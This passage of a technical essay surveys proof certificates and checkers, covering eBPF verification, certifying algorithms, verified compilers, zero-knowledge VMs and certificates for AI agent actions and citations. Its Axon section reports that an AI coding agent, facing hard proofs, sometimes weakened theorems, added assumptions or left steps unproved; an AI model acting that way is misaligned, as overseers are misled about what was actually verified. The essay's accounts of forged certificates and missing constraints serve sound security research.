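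Sun reports that BCF let the kernel verify 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. But unlike foundational proof-carrying code, BCF enlarges the trusted base, because the kernel still relies on the whole verifier and now also on a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. Sun argues that this is acceptable because solvers run to more than 500,000 lines, and because the checker's rules are independent, so a developer can understand or add one without considering the rest.

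### Thirteen bugs and a verified replacement

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while describing it formally in Lean.

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a check | 1 |
| Unsound proof rules | 6 |
| Missing checks on what a rule receives | 4 |
| Memory errors | 2 |

For the unchecked steps, the checker read the premises and accepted whatever conclusion the producer had written. These steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the certificates for 361 program files, and one of the 33 steps in the buffer proof was unchecked. Some of the unsound rules, such as a ≤ a ⊕ 8 above, would be correct for ordinary integers but fail when a large result wraps around.

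Cai and colleagues then forged certificates, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted them. One forgery worked for every formula, even one that is always true. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check. The damage was limited because BCF was still a proposal, which Sun had posted as a request for comments and enabled only for privileged users. Cai and colleagues applied the patches to their own test kernels.

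Sun had tested the checker on example programs and on formulas with proofs from cvc5, using tools that detect memory errors, and found none. But testing with valid proofs cannot reveal a missing check, because a checker that accepts everything would also pass.

The replacement, Keel, accepts the same certificates. Cai and colleagues first wrote it as a Lean program and proved it sound. Their proof uses an invariant much like the one for the largest-number program: every conclusion reached so far follows from the formula the certificate is meant to refute. They proved that each of the 50 proof rules preserves this invariant, so if the last conclusion is "false", nothing can satisfy the formula. They found one of the wraparound bugs when they tried and failed to prove BCF's version of a rule.

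The kernel cannot run Lean programs, so Cai and colleagues wrote a C version of the checker, about 6,600 lines long, and proved three things about it. The C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. It makes no memory errors, even if the kernel fails to allocate the memory it requests. Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, which stops an attacker from stalling the kernel with a small certificate that takes a long time to check.

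The comparison between Keel and BCF's checker used programs from BCF's own collection. The kernels loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files and rejected the other 362. Of 1,891 separate certificates, both checkers accepted the same 1,522, and Keel accepted another 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected. Keel rejected the forgeries and processed 64 million randomly altered certificates without a crash, hang or memory leak. Inside the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's checker but used slightly more memory.

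Keel's proofs depend on several things that they do not establish. Cai and colleagues list the eBPF verifier, which constructs the formula, their definitions of fixed-width arithmetic and a small subset of C, their description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Lean must also be trusted. If the verifier constructs the wrong formula, the program may be unsafe even when Keel correctly establishes that the formula is unsatisfiable.

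AI tools helped write most of Keel, including its proofs, and also helped with the printing program. Lean checks the proofs, but no proof covers the printing program, so a sceptic would do better to read its 268 lines than the more than 65,000 lines of proof about the C code.

The claim that a loaded program is safe also depends on the kernel correctly translating eBPF code into machine code after checking it, because a mistake in translation could undo the guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes another design, in which certificates supply loop invariants so that the kernel no longer has to search for them. Fink lists the relation between checked code and translated code among the topics still to discuss. A central problem for that design is writing one safety policy that covers every kernel function an eBPF program can call and keeping it up to date as those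 functions change.

### Bugs beyond the reach of the proofs

A test of lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, gives a rough idea of where bugs remain after verification. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original data. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer describes asking an AI agent to break it. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

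The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. About 105.8 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code but revealed two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It used the file size declared in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file could make it run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. When a program tried to allocate an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved only a few bytes.

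The runtime bug is more serious because it affected every version of Lean up to then. It did not make any theorem about lean-zip false, because the theorems describe Lean programs as mathematical functions. The trusted base therefore has to include whatever makes a real computer behave like those functions.

The theorem about compression explains only part of the verified code's clean result. It covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas five of the six interfaces under attack read files from elsewhere, which may be malformed. Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any Lean program, probably provided much of the protection there.

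*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews two verified cryptographic libraries that the company Cryspen helps to maintain. One of them, HACL*, has 135,000 lines of generated code, which Firefox and Linux use, and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Most of the bugs that users found over nine years were in the unverified code, for instance in code that handles byte order on unusual processors. The newer library, libcrux, had a bug in a substitute for a missing processor feature and another in an unverified wrapper.

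Bhargavan writes that large verified components have remained free of bugs. But the developers of HACL* twice found a mistake in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. Both times, the verified code met the specification but was presumably wrong for its users.

Cryspen also does not guarantee that the compiled code resists side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from measurements such as running time. Programmers write cryptographic code so that its timing does not depend on the secret, but a compiler may rearrange the code and reintroduce the dependence. Bhargavan is describing the company's own products, and bug counts depend on how hard people look for bugs. The account is still useful because most of it concerns failures and it is consistent with the lean-zip test about where bugs tend to be.

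### Small, independent and verified checkers

The oldest remedy is to keep the trusted program small enough to read. Princeton's checker used no software libraries, so that a determined reader could examine even its machine code. Widely used proof assistants have larger kernels, partly because they must check far bigger proofs reasonably quickly. On a Lean forum, van Doorn (2025) wrote that Lean's kernel has about 20,000 lines, but warned that some details might be wrong.

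A consumer can also run several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. Van Doorn mentions two for Lean, lean4lean and nanoda, each with about 6,000 to 8,000 lines, which can check the whole of Lean's main mathematical library. Comparing checkers also helps to find bugs, since if two disagree on whether a certificate is valid, at least one of them must be wrong. But two checkers that implement the same unsound rule are not independent in this respect, and both will accept a false proof that relies on it. Running more checkers also doesn't help to detect a badly chosen theorem.

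Keel is an example of the third remedy, a checker with its own proof of correctness. Tan describes work that goes further, using CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to build proof checkers whose guarantees cover the final machine code. The compiler and the printing program then no longer need to be trusted, but the proof assistant used to prove the compiler correct still does.

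All three remedies leave the formal description of the system to human judgement. Blech (2011), in *A Tool for the Certification of PLCs based on a Coq Semantics*, deals with this in certificates for industrial controllers. A program translates the controller's design into a formal description, and Blech counts this program as part of the trusted base. Its output is readable, so an experienced engineer can compare the description with the original design.

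### Why the regress ends in trust

A proof that a checker is sound must itself be checked, which raises the question of whether that second checker is sound. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, phrases the question as "do you have a proof that your proof-checker is sound?" The Princeton group responded by building the smallest and simplest checker it could, using the most trustworthy published methods. The consumer then has to read the checker's code or rely on people who have.

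Another proof would not remove the need for trust. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Even if a system could, the proof would be little evidence, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. A stronger system can supply the proof, but then somebody has to trust the stronger system. A proof about a checker also concerns only a formal description of the checker and its computer. Engineers have to inspect and test the physical computer to judge whether it fits that description.

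Some stopping points are still better than others. A kernel developer considering Keel already trusts the C compiler, which builds the rest of Linux, and the eBPF verifier, which checks every other eBPF program. Keel adds Lean and a 268-line printing program to what the developer must trust, along with a set of definitions of arithmetic, C and a few kernel functions. BCF's checker would add about 5,000 lines of C, in which Cai and colleagues have already found 13 bugs.

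## Certificates for algorithms, compilers and cryptographic computations

Proof-carrying code attaches a certificate to a program before it runs. A certificate can also accompany a single answer. For example, an algorithm that finds the largest number in a list can return that number's position as a certificate.

### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, a certificate that the output is correct. Given an input x, the algorithm produces an answer y and a certificate w, and a checker examines all three. The check must be easy, and there must be a simple proof that if the checker accepts, y is a correct answer for x. A complete record of the computation would fail the second requirement, because a faulty program can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a wrong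 answer.

One of their examples is deciding whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. It is bipartite if someone can colour every node red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. Suppose the nodes are five dinner guests, A to E, and an edge joins each pair who refuse to share a table. The graph is bipartite if two tables are enough to keep those pairs apart.

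Suppose a graph has edges A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. The certificate that it is bipartite is a colouring with A, C and E red and B and D green. The checker confirms that each of the four edges has one red end and one green end. This proves the graph is bipartite, because "bipartite" means that such a colouring exists.

If E and A also quarrel, the graph gains the edge E–A and the answer becomes "no". The certificate is now the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A. The checker confirms that the graph contains all these edges, that they lead back to the start and that their number is odd. A short argument shows why such a cycle rules out a two-colouring. Colours must alternate around the cycle, so after five steps A would need the opposite of its own colour.

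A small change to the usual method produces either certificate. The algorithm colours one node red, then takes the coloured nodes in turn, gives their uncoloured neighbours the other colour and records which node each colour came from. In the second graph, it colours A red, then B and E green, then C red (from B) and D red (from E). The edge C–D now has two red ends. According to the records, C's colour came from A through B, and D's came from A through E. The four edges on these two paths and the edge C–D form the odd cycle.

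Every graph that isn't bipartite contains an odd cycle, which guarantees that a certificate exists. The consumer doesn't need to know this theorem, because it matters for completeness and not for soundness.

A passed check establishes only that the program's answer for one graph is correct. The program may be wrong about the next graph, in which case the checker should reject its answer. McConnell and colleagues show that a record of the computation, which is not enough on its own, becomes a certificate when combined with the program's text and a formal proof that the program is correct. This works for any deterministic program that accepts every input and has such a proof. The researchers note the resemblance to proof-carrying code and admit that nobody would want to do this in practice.

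The practical use of certifying algorithms has been traced to a bug in LEDA, a popular library of graph algorithms. From 1991, LEDA included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The published algorithm was correct, but the implementation was not, and the developers took some days to find the mistake. The program already supplied a planar embedding with each "yes", but nothing with a "no". The developers changed it to accompany each "no" with a part of the graph that cannot be drawn without crossings. The planarity program has about 900 lines, and its checkers have 130.

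### When acceptance depends on a theorem

A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a node, and a common task is to find the largest one. It is easy to check that a set of edges is a matching, but harder to check that no matching is larger.

In the first dinner graph, A–B and C–D form a matching of two edges. To certify that two is the maximum, the producer marks nodes B and D. Every edge touches at least one of them, and the edges of a matching cannot share a node, so no matching has more than two edges. The general certificate, which McConnell and colleagues call an odd-set cover, also allows groups of nodes with a common label. A group of k nodes can contain at most k/2 edges of a matching, rounded down.

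LEDA's checker for this certificate has 26 lines, and its developers thought such programs were so simple that they were evidently correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that an attempt at formal verification showed that the checker never tested whether the edges in the matching belonged to the graph. The code printed in the paper uses the matching only to count its edges, so it would also accept A–B and B–C as a matching, although they share B. The theorem about odd-set covers was correct, but the checker did not test all its conditions.

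A checker can also test the right conditions and apply the theorem where it does not hold. Suppose a program reports the cost D(v) of the cheapest route from a start s to every other node v. McConnell and colleagues prove that the costs are correct if three conditions hold:

- D(s) = 0;
- D(v) ≤ D(u) + c for every edge from u to v with cost c;
- for every v other than s, some edge into v makes this an equality.

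The proof assumes that every edge has a positive length. If an edge from s to u has length 1, and the edges from u to v and from v back to u have length 0, the shortest distances from s to u and v are both 1. But a program that reports a distance of 0 for every node also meets all three conditions, because the zero-length edges let u and v justify each other's distances. Giving each node an extra number, which must increase along every zero-length edge used to justify a distance, rules out this circularity.

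McConnell and colleagues also warn that a checker for a sorting program must do more than confirm that the output is in order. A program that always returned [1, 2, 3] would pass that test. The checker must also compare the output's elements with those of the original input, using a copy that the program cannot alter.

### A program analysis as the certificate

An analysis of a program is also the output of an algorithm, so it can serve as a certificate. In abstraction-carrying code, which Albert, Arenas and colleagues (2010) describe in *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*, the producer's analyser goes over the program repeatedly, broadening its description of what the program can do until another pass changes nothing. The producer sends the final description to the consumer, who makes a single pass to confirm that the description no longer changes and then compares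 it with the safety policy.

One example is a program that can return either 1 or 1.0. If an analyser processes 1 first, it initially describes the result as an integer. When it reaches 1.0, it broadens the description to "real number" and makes another pass to confirm that the description is stable. A consumer who receives "real number" can check in one pass that it covers both cases. This description satisfies a policy that requires a real number, but not one that requires an integer.

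The producer can omit from the certificate whatever the consumer can work out during its one pass. In Albert and colleagues' experiments, this reduced certificate size by a factor of 3.35 without slowing the check.

If the check passes, the description covers everything the program can do, but it may also cover much more. For example, "real number" includes 2.7, which this program never returns. A policy check based on the description can therefore fail even though the program complies.

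### Compilers

The safety proofs from Necula and Lee's Touchstone compiler did not reveal a compiler error that produced wrong but type-safe code. To rule out such errors, a certificate has to relate the compiled code to the source program. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) writes S for the source program, C for the compiled code and S ≈ C for the claim that compilation preserved the program's meaning.

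This claim has several possible definitions. A useful one applies when S cannot go wrong, for instance by dividing by zero. It requires every observable behaviour of C to be a possible observable behaviour of S. Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong.

A verified compiler has a formal proof that S ≈ C holds whenever the compiler produces code. This proof covers all source programs, so individual compilations need no certificate.

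In translation validation, a separate program called a validator runs after each compilation, examines the source program S and the compiled code C, and accepts if it can establish S ≈ C. In credible compilation, the compiler also supplies a proof of S ≈ C for the validator to check. Leroy shows that an untrusted compiler with a validator that has been proved correct gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. No validator can decide every case, so it must reject whenever it cannot establish S ≈ C. If the rejected step was only an optimization, the compiler can keep the unoptimized code.

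A certifying compiler, such as Touchstone, supplies a proof that the compiled code C meets some specification. The proof need not mention the source program S. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number". If S prints 7 and C prints 11, C meets the specification, but S ≈ C is false.

Even S ≈ C leaves out some properties a user may care about. Observable behaviour in this definition excludes running time, so correctly compiled code can still leak secrets through its timing. The definition also places no requirements on C if S can go wrong.

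### Axon: optimizations that nobody audited

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Axon breaks a program into elementary instructions, optimizes them and translates the result into ARM machine code. The agent proved the basic translation correct for all programs, but it did not prove the optimizations correct.

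Each optimization in Axon returns a changed program and a certificate. The certificate lists facts that hold at particular points in each program, such as "x equals 5", and relations between the two programs, such as "x in the new program equals y in the old one". If the checker accepts the certificate, the new program can only behave in ways the old one could. If the checker rejects it, Axon continues with the old program.

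The checker has about 1,000 lines, and its correctness proof has over 4,500. The optimizations total about 1,350 lines, roughly half of which generate certificates. Rinard did not examine any of this code.

One optimization moves the assignment of a constant out of a loop so that it runs only once. An early version assumed that a variable set to a constant anywhere in a loop has that value throughout the loop. This is false for a loop that sets x to 1 and later to 2, and the checker rejected the certificate. A faulty optimization therefore leaves programs slower than they could be but still correct. The optimization still worked on loops that set the variable to only one constant, where the assumption held.

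The checker also rejected some correct certificates because it could not handle comparisons with a constant on the left, and the agent had to extend it. But most changes to the optimizations needed no new proof. Within minutes, the agent wrote a new method for assigning values to registers that made programs up to 1.85 times as fast.

The agent also wrote the definitions that the correctness theorems depend on, about 200 lines for the source language and 500 for the processor. The source parser and the program that prints the machine code, about 1,230 lines together, are unverified. Rinard scanned all these parts and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. When a proof was hard, the agent sometimes tried to weaken the theorem, add an assumption or leave a step unproved. Lean reports unproved steps, but it would accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem.

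Testing caught an error that a proof could easily have missed. Axon was storing values in register x18, which macOS reserves. The formal definition describes the processor, not the operating system, so it did not include this restriction. The agent added a separate check.

Axon's definition also gets one arithmetic instruction slightly wrong. The instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The real processor rounds only the final result, but the definition rounds after each step. With two significant digits, rounding only at the end gives 0.01 for 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2, while first rounding 1.21 to 1.2 gives 0.

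### Succinct proofs about hidden data

Axon's checker can read both programs in full, whereas a succinct cryptographic proof lets the consumer check a claim about data that may stay hidden. The producer and consumer agree on a relation R. The proof is a short certificate that the producer knows data w that satisfy R together with public data x. For example, x might be a program's input and output, and w every intermediate step of its run. The consumer can check the proof in milliseconds even if the run took hours.

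*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in such systems, explains how developers write R as equations. Most systems use arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. Developers need some ingenuity to express other kinds of conditions as equations. To express "X is not 0", the developer asks the producer for a hidden number H and requires X · H = 1. Modulo 7, if X is 3 then H can be 5, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. A suitable H exists for every X except 0, so the equation expresses the condition exactly.

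To avoid sending all the hidden data, the producer encodes them in polynomials and commits to these, which prevents later changes. The consumer then tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if p is much larger than d, a false equation will almost certainly fail. In practice, a hash function usually replaces the consumer's random choices, so the producer can send the whole proof in one message. A false claim still has a tiny chance of passing, and that chance stays tiny only if the producer cannot break the cryptography.

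A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) applies this method to ordinary programs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a zkVM runs a program and records the registers, memory and other values at each instruction in a large table. The equations are supposed to ensure that every row follows the processor's rules. Developers write the equations once for all programs, and a production system has hundreds of thousands of them.

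### When the relation omits a constraint

If developers leave out an equation, a dishonest producer can choose the values that equation should have fixed. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives the simple example of a program that adds 3 and 1. With an equation missing, the remaining ones no longer force the result to be 4.

Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, report a similar failure in RISC Zero, a zkVM already in use. They altered the producer's software and obtained a valid proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The instruction should read two registers, one holding 7 and the other 5. Because a constraint was missing, the producer could use 7 for both, and 7 divided by 7 leaves no remainder. The bug affected every instruction with three register operands and had survived earlier security audits. RISC Zero's developers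 classified it as critical and paid a $50,000 reward. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), nevertheless rates the bug's severity as low.

Wen and colleagues give the example of a single missing range check in another system, OpenVM. Some instructions contain a 12-bit number, which OpenVM splits into a low part a and a high part b, so that the number equals a + 256b. b should be below 16. In 12 bits, −1 is stored as 4,095, which gives a = 255 and b = 15. Without the check on b, a producer could use b = 31 instead and continue the calculation with 8,191.

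The cryptography worked in both systems. Each proof correctly established that some hidden data satisfied R, but R also allowed runs that no real processor could produce. The false step is in data the consumer never receives, so the consumer cannot trace it the way they could trace an odd cycle on the graph.

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly from security audits. Of these, 99 were in the coded relations, and 95 of those involved too few constraints. The most common cause was a mistake in translating the program's logic into equations. The figures depend on what auditors looked for and published, and many reports did not include a working attack. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack, but they note that hidden data can make an attack hard to detect.

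Ordinary tests rarely find missing constraints because an honest producer computes the right values anyway. The tester has to tamper with the hidden data and see whether the proof still passes, as Hochrainer and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues tamper at steps where a particular rule should apply, such as the one for division by zero. Of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, 28 of them missing constraints, their tool found 25 and Hochrainer and colleagues' tool found 5. It also found 14 new bugs, which the developers have since fixed. But it missed about a third of the known bugs, so when it finds none, that is weak evidence that R is complete.

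### Certificates for an agent's actions

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes a four-step procedure that requires a succinct proof for some actions by AI agents, such as approving an invoice, before another system accepts them.

1. The operator writes the policy as a logical predicate.
2. A compiler turns the predicate and the details of the action into equations.
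3. The agent, or a program working with it, produces a proof that some hidden data satisfy the equations.
4. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

The translation represents "true" by 0 and "false" by any positive number. The equation s = t becomes (s − t)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a policy requires that an invoice total t equals the 400 euros ordered and that the approver a is employee 1 or 2. It becomes:

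(t − 400)² + (a − 1)² · (a − 2)² = 0

The left side is 0 for an invoice of 400 euros approved by employee 2. It is 4 if employee 3 approves the same invoice, and 100 if employee 2 approves an invoice of 410 euros.

This translation is exact for ordinary whole numbers, because a sum of squares is 0 only if every square is 0. It can fail modulo a prime. An invoice of 401 euros approved by employee 3 gives 1 + 4 = 5, which counts as 0 modulo 5 even though the invoice breaks both rules. The same can happen with many larger primes. Gabbay suggests, among other options, proof systems that work with integers, and requires the compiler to keep zero and positive values distinct. A compiler that didn't would introduce an error much like a missing constraint.

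Gabbay states that a certificate does not prove that the policy was wisely chosen, that the compiler has no bugs or that the proof system's settings were chosen properly. It also cannot show that the order for 400 euros was genuine. In 2026 the proposal was still mainly a mathematical framework, and work on turning it into practical cryptographic schemes was continuing.

### What each certificate leaves unsaid

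An accepted two-colouring leaves the least room for error, because the checker directly tests the definition of "bipartite". The result can be wrong only if the checker or the list of edges is wrong. Using an odd cycle to certify that a graph is not bipartite also requires a one-sentence proof that no bipartite graph contains one. A zkVM's equations, however, are meant to represent what a processor's manual specifies, and a policy for an agent is meant to represent what its operator considers acceptable. A person has to judge how well they do so.

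| Certificate | What the checker computes | What acceptance implies | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colouring | whether the ends of each edge differ in colour | this graph is bipartite | whether the list of edges is accurate |
| Odd cycle | whether the edges exist, form a cycle and are odd in number | this graph is not bipartite | whether the list of edges is accurate |
| Route costs | three conditions on the costs | the costs are the lowest, if every edge has a positive cost | whether the edge costs are accurate |
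| Program analysis | one more pass, then a comparison with the policy | the program complies with the policy | what the program does within the policy's limits |
| Safety proof from a certifying compiler | whether the proof fits the compiled code | the code meets the safety policy | whether the code does what the source program does |
| Axon's optimization certificate | whether the listed facts and relations hold | the new program behaves only as the old one could | whether the old program was right, and whether the real machine matches its definition |
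| Succinct proof of a program's run | a random test of the coded equations | almost certainly, some hidden data satisfy them | whether the equations allow only real runs, and whether the program was the right one |
| Succinct proof for an agent's action | the same kind of test, on an encoded policy | almost certainly, some hidden data satisfy the encoded policy | whether the encoding is faithful, the policy sensible and the input facts true |

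## Implemented predicates, and how running one differs from proving a property

Ordinary code can enforce a policy for an AI agent without cryptography. For example, before the agent deletes a file, the code can test whether the file is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder. But the user cares about whether they still need the file, which these tests don't establish.

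Code like this is an implemented predicate: a predicate that exists as code, so that "it holds" means only that the code returned true. Write p for the code and P for the property it stands for. Here p(x) means that file x passed the three tests, and P(x) means that the user no longer needs x. Three claims about them are easy to confuse:

- p returned true on this output. For example, notes.txt passed the tests.
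- p returns true on every output of a certain program. For example, every file the agent ever deletes passes the tests.
- p implies P. Any file that passes the tests is one the user no longer needs.

Running p once on notes.txt establishes that this file passed, but nothing about the next file. Showing that every deleted file passed p requires a proof about the agent's software. That proof is easy if the software runs p before each deletion and stops when p returns false.

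Neither claim shows that p implies P. Suppose the user reads a file of passwords daily but last edited it a year ago. If p measures age from the last edit, the file passes. A proof that the agent deletes only files that pass would be valid, but the user would still lose the passwords.

A bridge assumption links a formal predicate to the real-world property people care about. Here, the assumption is that the user no longer needs any file that passes p. A bug in p can also make this assumption false. If a programmer types 3 days instead of 30, p returns true for a four-day-old draft the user may still need.

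### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs and that some programs have and others lack.

The largest-number task shows why. For any program Q that needs no input, we can build a program R that takes a list of n numbers and runs Q for n steps. If Q is still running, R returns the largest number in the list. If Q has finished, R returns the largest number plus 1, which is wrong.

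If Q never finishes, R is correct on every non-empty list. If Q finishes after 1,000 steps, R is wrong on every list with 1,000 or more elements. A program that could decide whether R is correct could therefore decide whether Q ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every Q.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for verifiers that may answer "true" or "don't know". A verifier whose "true" is always right must answer "don't know" about some programs that have the property, unless every program has it or none does.

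A certificate gives the checker an easier task, because it only has to decide whether the proof that came with R is valid.

A sound checker must reject some correct programs, whatever certificate the producer sends. Suppose every correct program had a certificate the checker would accept. A program could then determine whether Q ever finishes by running Q while trying every possible certificate for R. Either Q would finish, or the checker would accept a certificate showing that it never does. Again, this would contradict Turing's proof that no program can determine this for every Q.

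Some properties avoid this limitation. If a program finishes on the input 5, a record of its run certifies that it does, so every program with this property has a certificate. When the property is correctness on all inputs, there is usually no set of certificates that covers every correct program. In practice, though, producers rarely encounter programs as contrived as R.

Rice's theorem does not rule out checking a single output, such as a file or a quotation, because the output is a finite object and the check only has to run p on it. It is harder to determine whether p implies P.

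### Three kinds of bridge

Sometimes p implies P by definition. For example, a program that checks a two-colouring of a graph tests whether each edge joins a red node to a green one. A graph with such a colouring is bipartite by definition, so the consumer needs only correct code and an accurate list of edges.

In other cases, somebody has proved within a mathematical model that p implies P. In the system that *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes, a language model proposes a candidate certificate for a theorem, and an automatic solver or Lean confirms that the candidate meets a fixed list of conditions. For each type of task, a separate Lean proof shows that the theorem holds if a candidate meets the conditions. Without that proof, the theorem could be false even if a candidate met every condition.

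If nobody has proved that passing the check implies the original claim, a reader can compare the code with the claim. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics problems, uses generated Python programs to check the objects that models construct. A program for checking tournament schedules might confirm that no team plays twice in one round without testing that every pair of teams meets. *ComBench* therefore audits each program, with a language model's help, to see whether it tests what the problem asked for.

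Often the link between passing p and having the property is empirical. No proof can establish that people don't need files they haven't edited for a month. The useful evidence is the fraction of files passing p that their owners turned out not to need, which depends on which owners and files somebody examined.

A pass on the same predicate p can establish one property by definition while leaving another as an empirical question. Suppose p checks that a two-colouring of dinner guests gives different colours to any two who quarrel. A pass shows by definition that the graph of their quarrels is bipartite, but whether seating the guests at two tables by colour will keep the evening peaceful is an empirical question.

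### A citation checker

Consider a checker for a language model's answers. Each answer makes a claim, cites a document and quotes from it. The checker returns true if the quotation occurs, character for character, in the cited document. Suppose the document is this invented trial report:

> In a twelve-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in participants under 60 but not in those over 60.

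All four of these answers pass:

| Claim | Quotation | Relation of the document to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure in participants under 60. | "The drug lowered blood pressure in participants under 60" | supports it |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in participants under 60 and had no side effects. | "The drug lowered blood pressure in participants under 60" | supports only the first half |
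| The drug is cheaper than its rivals. | "The trial lasted twelve weeks" | contains nothing about it |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in participants over 60. | "lower blood pressure in participants over 60" | contradicts it |

The quotation about participants over 60 is exact, but it starts just after the word "not".

If the property P is "the quoted words occur in the document", the implemented predicate p implies P by definition. If P is "the document supports the whole claim", whether p implies P is an empirical question, and three of the four answers satisfy p but not P. If P is "the claim is true", the document also has to be correct.

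The checker never reads the claim, so better text matching would not help. Someone could replace every claim in the table with its opposite, and all four answers would still pass. The checker also rejects some good answers, such as one that quotes the right sentence but uses a different style of apostrophe.

People who study citations also separate these properties. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats a citation as accurate if the source supports the citing author's statement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citations, includes a prompt that tells a language model to check separately that the quoted words appear on the cited page and that the page supports the specific claim rather than merely discussing the same area of law.

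Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured the gap for medical answers. They gave 14 language models 222 questions about clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked for a verbatim quotation with each claim. A program checked the quotations, allowing for differences in formatting and for omissions marked by an ellipsis. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported the claim. Four of the 14 models show how much the results varied:

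| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims with one that gives full support | Full support among claims with a verbatim quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 44% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how likely a passed quotation test was to mean full support for each model. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5 passed the test almost equally often, but GPT-5 mini's passes were about twice as likely to mean full support. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed far less often than Claude Opus 5, but its passes were slightly more likely to mean full support.

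Most of the claims that lacked full support were partly supported. Claude Opus 5's quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The guidelines usually supported the claims, but the model had quoted too little of the text.

The judging model received only the question, the claim and the quotations, so it could not detect a "not" just before a quotation. The results may overstate support in such cases.

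### Certificates that rely on a model's judgement

A checker that takes the claim into account has to interpret ordinary language, so it usually relies on another model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes certificates for such systems and uses Lean to prove properties of them. The test results below come from the same paper, and Koomullil works at a company, Ascendr.

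Koomullil distinguishes semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, from computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification, given the system's inputs. The certificates are meant to provide only computational verification.

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes an earlier system in which a machine-learning model scores how well each element of a patent claim matches a product, and Lean certifies the calculation that combines the scores. If the model gives a high score to a component that the product lacks, the certificate is still valid. Koomullil compares this to a formally verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever figures the user enters. The only case study used an invented claim about a memory module, so it provides no evidence about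 accuracy on real patents.

The later paper applies the idea to answers based on retrieved documents:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, each with a weight.
2. A model compares each claim with the documents and gives it one score for support and another for contradiction.
3. Code compares the scores with thresholds and marks the claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both scores are high) or unknown (neither is).
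4. Code releases the answer only if supported claims carry enough of the total weight, and contradicted and contested claims carry little enough.

One of Koomullil's examples is a medical answer with five claims:

| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 | supported |
| Recommended drug | 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | supported |
| How often to take it | 1 | 0.81 | 0.02 | supported |
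| No allergy problem | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | unknown |

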